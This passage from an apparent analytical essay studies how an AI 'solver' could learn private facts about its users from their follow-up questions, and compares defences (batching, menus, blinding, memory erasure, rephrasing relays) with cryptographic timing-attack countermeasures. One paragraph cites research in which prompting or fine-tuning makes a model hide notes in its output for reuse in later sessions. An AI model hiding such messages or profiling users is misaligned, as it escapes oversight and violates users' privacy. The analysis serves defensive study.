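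Suppose a solver is trying to find out which of 64 equally likely levels of knowledge a user has. Each answer includes a remark that only people above a certain level, k, understand. The user's next batch of questions shows which remarks they understood, so the solver learns from each remark whether the user's level is at most k. One round consists of a batch of m answers and the questions that follow it.

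The solver has to choose all m remarks before it sees any reaction. Anyone who understands a difficult remark also understands the easier ones, so the solver learns only how many of the m remarks the user understood. There are m + 1 possible results, from none to all of them. Each result leaves one group of levels, which the next round can split into m + 1 smaller groups. After r rounds, the number of groups is therefore

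(m + 1)ʳ

up to the maximum of 64. No strategy can produce more, because each round has only m + 1 possible results. With six remarks in total, the best strategies give:

| Rounds | Remarks per round | Groups | Bits | Guessing probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 2.81 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 4.73 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 1 | 64 | 6 | 1 |

Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, analyses the same search on a computer whose many processors look up several entries in a sorted list at once. With p processors, each step can cut the list into p + 1 parts, and no method is faster in the worst case. A thousand processors therefore search only about ten times as fast as one.

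A few rounds restore most of the solver's speed, which is less encouraging for someone trying to limit leakage. To identify the level for certain, the solver needs 63 remarks in a single round, 14 in two rounds, nine in three, and six in six rounds of one remark each.

How much batching helps also depends on the available actions. If the solver could ask about the binary digits of the level, six questions in one batch would identify it, so batching would give no protection. In the envelope example, a single small batch would protect the message well, but allowing even one more round would remove that protection.

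The main drawback for users is delay. If the solver misinterprets the first question in a batch, the user finds out only after the solver has answered the rest, and some of those answers may be useless. Users may also add explanations to prevent misinterpretation, so a batch can reveal more than the same number of separate questions.

### Choosing from a menu

A menu limits the user to k follow-ups, so each turn can leak at most log₂ k bits, by the same limit as in *Re-Search*. This holds whatever the solver's strategy, even if the user remembers earlier answers.

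With four options, each turn leaks at most 2 bits and ten turns leak at most 20. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so singling out one of them takes about 33 bits. Twenty bits would still leave nearly 8,000 candidates on average. But 20 bits could be enough if the solver already knew the user lived in a particular city of a million people. Even if the solver had no prior information, 17 turns could in principle be enough to identify someone. Most choices would reveal much less than 2 bits, because people with the same secret often choose different options.

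The limit applies only if the solver sees nothing but the menu choices. A free-text opening query can reveal more than all the choices that follow. When a user leaves also reveals information, but accounting for this raises the limit for ten turns only from 20 bits to about 20.4.

Timing matters much more. If the solver can see how long each choice took, to the nearest second and up to a minute, each turn has 240 possible observations instead of four, and the limit for ten turns rises to about 79 bits. A relay between the user and the solver could remove this signal by holding every choice until the full minute is up.

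Engineers often use a lower-overhead version called bucketing, in which a device returns its results only at certain fixed times. Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, show that this can fail even if there are only two possible times. In their example, the attacker names a position in the key, and the running time reveals whether the bit there is 0 or 1. The attacker can therefore read an n-bit key in n queries, without adapting any of them to earlier results. Similarly, a menu with only "yes" and "no" keeps the leakage per turn low but doesn't limit the total over many turns.

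Terauchi and Antonopoulos also prove that bucketing protects a system if the attacker's inputs don't affect its running time and its ordinary outputs are secure. Without noise, such a system takes the same time on every query, so with two buckets the timing reveals at most 1 bit in total.

The leakage also depends on who writes the menu. A solver that writes the options itself could choose ones that divide its users as evenly as possible, while one that has to use an expert's list has less control. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle instead restricts the answers to a menu, which limits the solver's actions but not what users can reveal.

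Menus make a solver much less useful when people want something that isn't listed. Even in *ASHABot*, 41% of the health workers' messages did not come from tapping a suggestion. A "something else" box would solve this, but the log₂ k-bit limit would not apply whenever someone used it.

### When the attacker loses control of the input

Cryptographers use a different method, called blinding, to weaken timing attacks. The device combines a message with a random number before decrypting it, and afterwards removes the number's effect from the result. The user gets the correct output, but the running time depends on a disguised message that the attacker neither chose nor saw.

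Backes and Köpf, in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, compare three attackers. One chooses each message, another sees random messages without choosing them, and the last sees only the measurements. Their example has four equally likely keys and two messages. One message separates keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4, and the other separates keys 2 and 3 from keys 1 and 4. The average uncertainty that remains is:

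| Measurements | Bits left, messages chosen | Bits left, messages known | Bits left, messages unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An attacker who sees the messages has to wait until both have occurred. One who doesn't see them can never tell key 1 from key 3, because each key gives either result half the time. Blinding therefore lowers the maximum leakage here from 2 bits to 1.5.

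It can lower the ceiling much further. Backes and Köpf also consider a device that reveals one bit of the key per query, like the one that defeats bucketing. If the attacker can't choose or see which bit it is, they can learn only how many 1s the key contains, however many measurements they make. For a 33-bit key, this is about 3.6 bits of information instead of 33.

But blinding doesn't always reduce the total an attacker can learn. Backes and Köpf tested an exponentiation circuit at sizes small enough for the leakage to be calculated. With blinding, the first measurement revealed almost half of the information about the key. Later measurements revealed less, but with enough of them the attacker could still learn the whole key.

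#### Counting the observations

Blinding also makes the order of the measurements irrelevant. With a fixed key and a fresh random number each time, the measurements are independent and have the same distribution, so the attacker loses no information by keeping only a tally of how often each running time occurred.

With four possible running times and 100 measurements, the number of possible tallies is:

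(103 × 102 × 101)/6 = 176,851

The leakage is at most the base-2 logarithm of this number, or about 17.4 bits. The general limit for 100 observations with four possible values is 200 bits. Doychev (2016), in *Tools for the Evaluation and Choice of Countermeasures against Side-Channel Attacks*, uses a simpler formula for b running times and n measurements, (b − 1) log₂(n + 1), which gives about 20 bits here. Doubling the number of measurements to 200 raises the exact figure by only 3 bits.

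*Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) proves tighter limits for an attacker who gets one guess at the key. It also shows that public-key systems that meet a standard definition of security still meet it under timing attacks if the device uses both blinding and bucketing. Doychev's method can compensate for remaining leakage with a longer key, but people can't make their personal facts harder to guess in this way.

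The same reasoning applies badly to people, because their queries are neither independent nor identically distributed. A follow-up depends on the last answer, and someone who has just learned what ransomware is won't ask again. The order of the questions can also reveal something by itself. Someone who asks how to restore files and then how to report an attack may be in a different situation from someone who asks the same questions in reverse. If the reasoning did apply, ten choices from a menu of four would leak at most 8.2 bits instead of 20.

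Free text also makes ignoring the order of queries less effective at reducing the limit, even when the order doesn't matter. If each of ten queries could be any of 10,000 kinds, the general limit is about 133 bits, and keeping only a tally of each kind reduces it to about 111. The reduction was large in the timing example because there were many measurements and few possible values, whereas a conversation usually has few queries and a huge number of possible ones.

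In a conversation, the nearest equivalent to blinding would be a relay that asks the solver for several acceptable answers and sends the user one at random, without telling the solver which. The solver could still learn from the user's next query, and could often tell from it which answer the user had read. It would then be in the same position as an attacker who knows the messages.

### Erasing the solver's memory

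*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three places where a chatbot can hold information: the model's weights, which stay fixed during ordinary use; the text of the current prompt; and logs, profiles and documents outside the model, which the product can add to later prompts. To erase a solver's memory between queries, its operator must start each prompt from scratch, keep stored records out of it, and avoid training the model on old queries.

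Erasure stops the solver from combining weak clues. In the slow-laptop example, a solver that sees only one follow-up to a neutral answer can guess with 60% accuracy whether the laptop is for work. If it remembered ten independent follow-ups, its accuracy would be 73%, and with 100 it would be 98%. Anyone who keeps logs of the follow-ups can still combine them and reach the higher accuracy.

Erasing the solver's memory doesn't necessarily stop steering, because the user still remembers the answers. In the best adaptive strategy for two answers, each choice depends only on the latest message, so a solver without memory can choose just as well.

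The solver gets less information, at least in the simplest case. If it has only the last follow-up, as a 0 or a 1, and no record of which fine answer it gave, that follow-up leaks 0.416 bits, compared with 1.009 bits for a solver with a record of the conversation. But a real follow-up might be "Can I copy the client files to a USB stick?", which suggests that the user had read the advice about work laptops. If the wording always shows which advice the user read, the solver can infer the previous follow-up and recover the full 1.009 bits.

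People also bring the history back deliberately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that anyone who wants to refine an earlier request has to put the relevant information in the new prompt. If they paste in the whole conversation, erasure has achieved nothing. Otherwise they have to explain their situation again for every question, which is tedious and can make each query reveal more than a short follow-up would.

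Pasted answers could also contain information that the user can't see. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) show in *Position* that prompting or fine-tuning can make a model leave hidden notes in its output and use them when that output comes back in a later session. They don't claim that current models do this unprompted.

### Sharing the questions among several people

If ten chemists each ask one question, instead of one chemist asking all ten, the solver has less chance to learn what any particular chemist knows or wants.

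This doesn't protect facts that the chemists share, such as what their laboratory is working on, and may even expose them faster. One person who gets the coarse answer twice may just repeat their first follow-up, but two people with the same secret could respond independently, which would raise the leakage from 0.531 to 0.742 bits.

How much the solver's answers influence later questions depends on what the chemists read. If no chemist sees the answers to another's questions, those answers can't shape what the others ask, but the others can't follow up on them either. If the chemists pass the answers on, each can continue where the last one stopped, but the solver's first answer can then affect what the second chemist asks. The second chemist's question will often repeat part of what the first revealed. Each new chemist also has to spend time learning the background.

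In the kind of audit Kumar and Garrabrant describe, keeping the people who judge the answers out of the conversation may be enough. The solver could then learn a lot about the questioners but much less about the judges. It would still learn about any standards the two groups share, and people who trained in the same field probably share many.

### Having a third party rephrase the questions

A third party can remove clues in the user's wording. For example, it might change "My PC wants money to free my locked files" to "How can someone recover files after a ransomware attack?" The new wording would hide the signs of inexperience that *ProfiLLM* uses to estimate expertise, but it would still reveal that someone probably has ransomware. Without those signs, the solver might give an answer that is too technical for the person who asked.

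If the rephraser knows nothing about the user except the query, the rephrased query can't reveal more about the user than the original did. The rephraser still sees the whole original query, so the user has to trust the rephraser instead of the solver. If the rephraser is another AI that keeps records, the user may gain very little.

Rephrasing can also enforce a menu without making the user read one. The user types freely, and the rephraser sends the solver the closest of k standard questions. With 1,000 standard questions, the limit is about 10 bits per turn, so four turns can still exceed 33 bits. A shorter list would lower the limit but make the solver more likely to answer a question the user didn't ask.

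The rephraser could also edit the solver's answers to remove remarks that the user didn't ask for. This would reduce the solver's influence, but it might also remove the warning the dental practice needed about medical records.

Follow-ups are the hardest queries to rephrase, particularly when the operator has erased the solver's memory. "How long do I have to report it?" can't be understood without the earlier messages, so the rephraser might write "How long does a dental practice have to report a ransomware attack?", which puts everything the user has revealed about their situation into one query. Asking about "an organisation that holds medical records" would reveal less and might well get the same answer, but the rephraser would need to know the law well enough to be sure it would.
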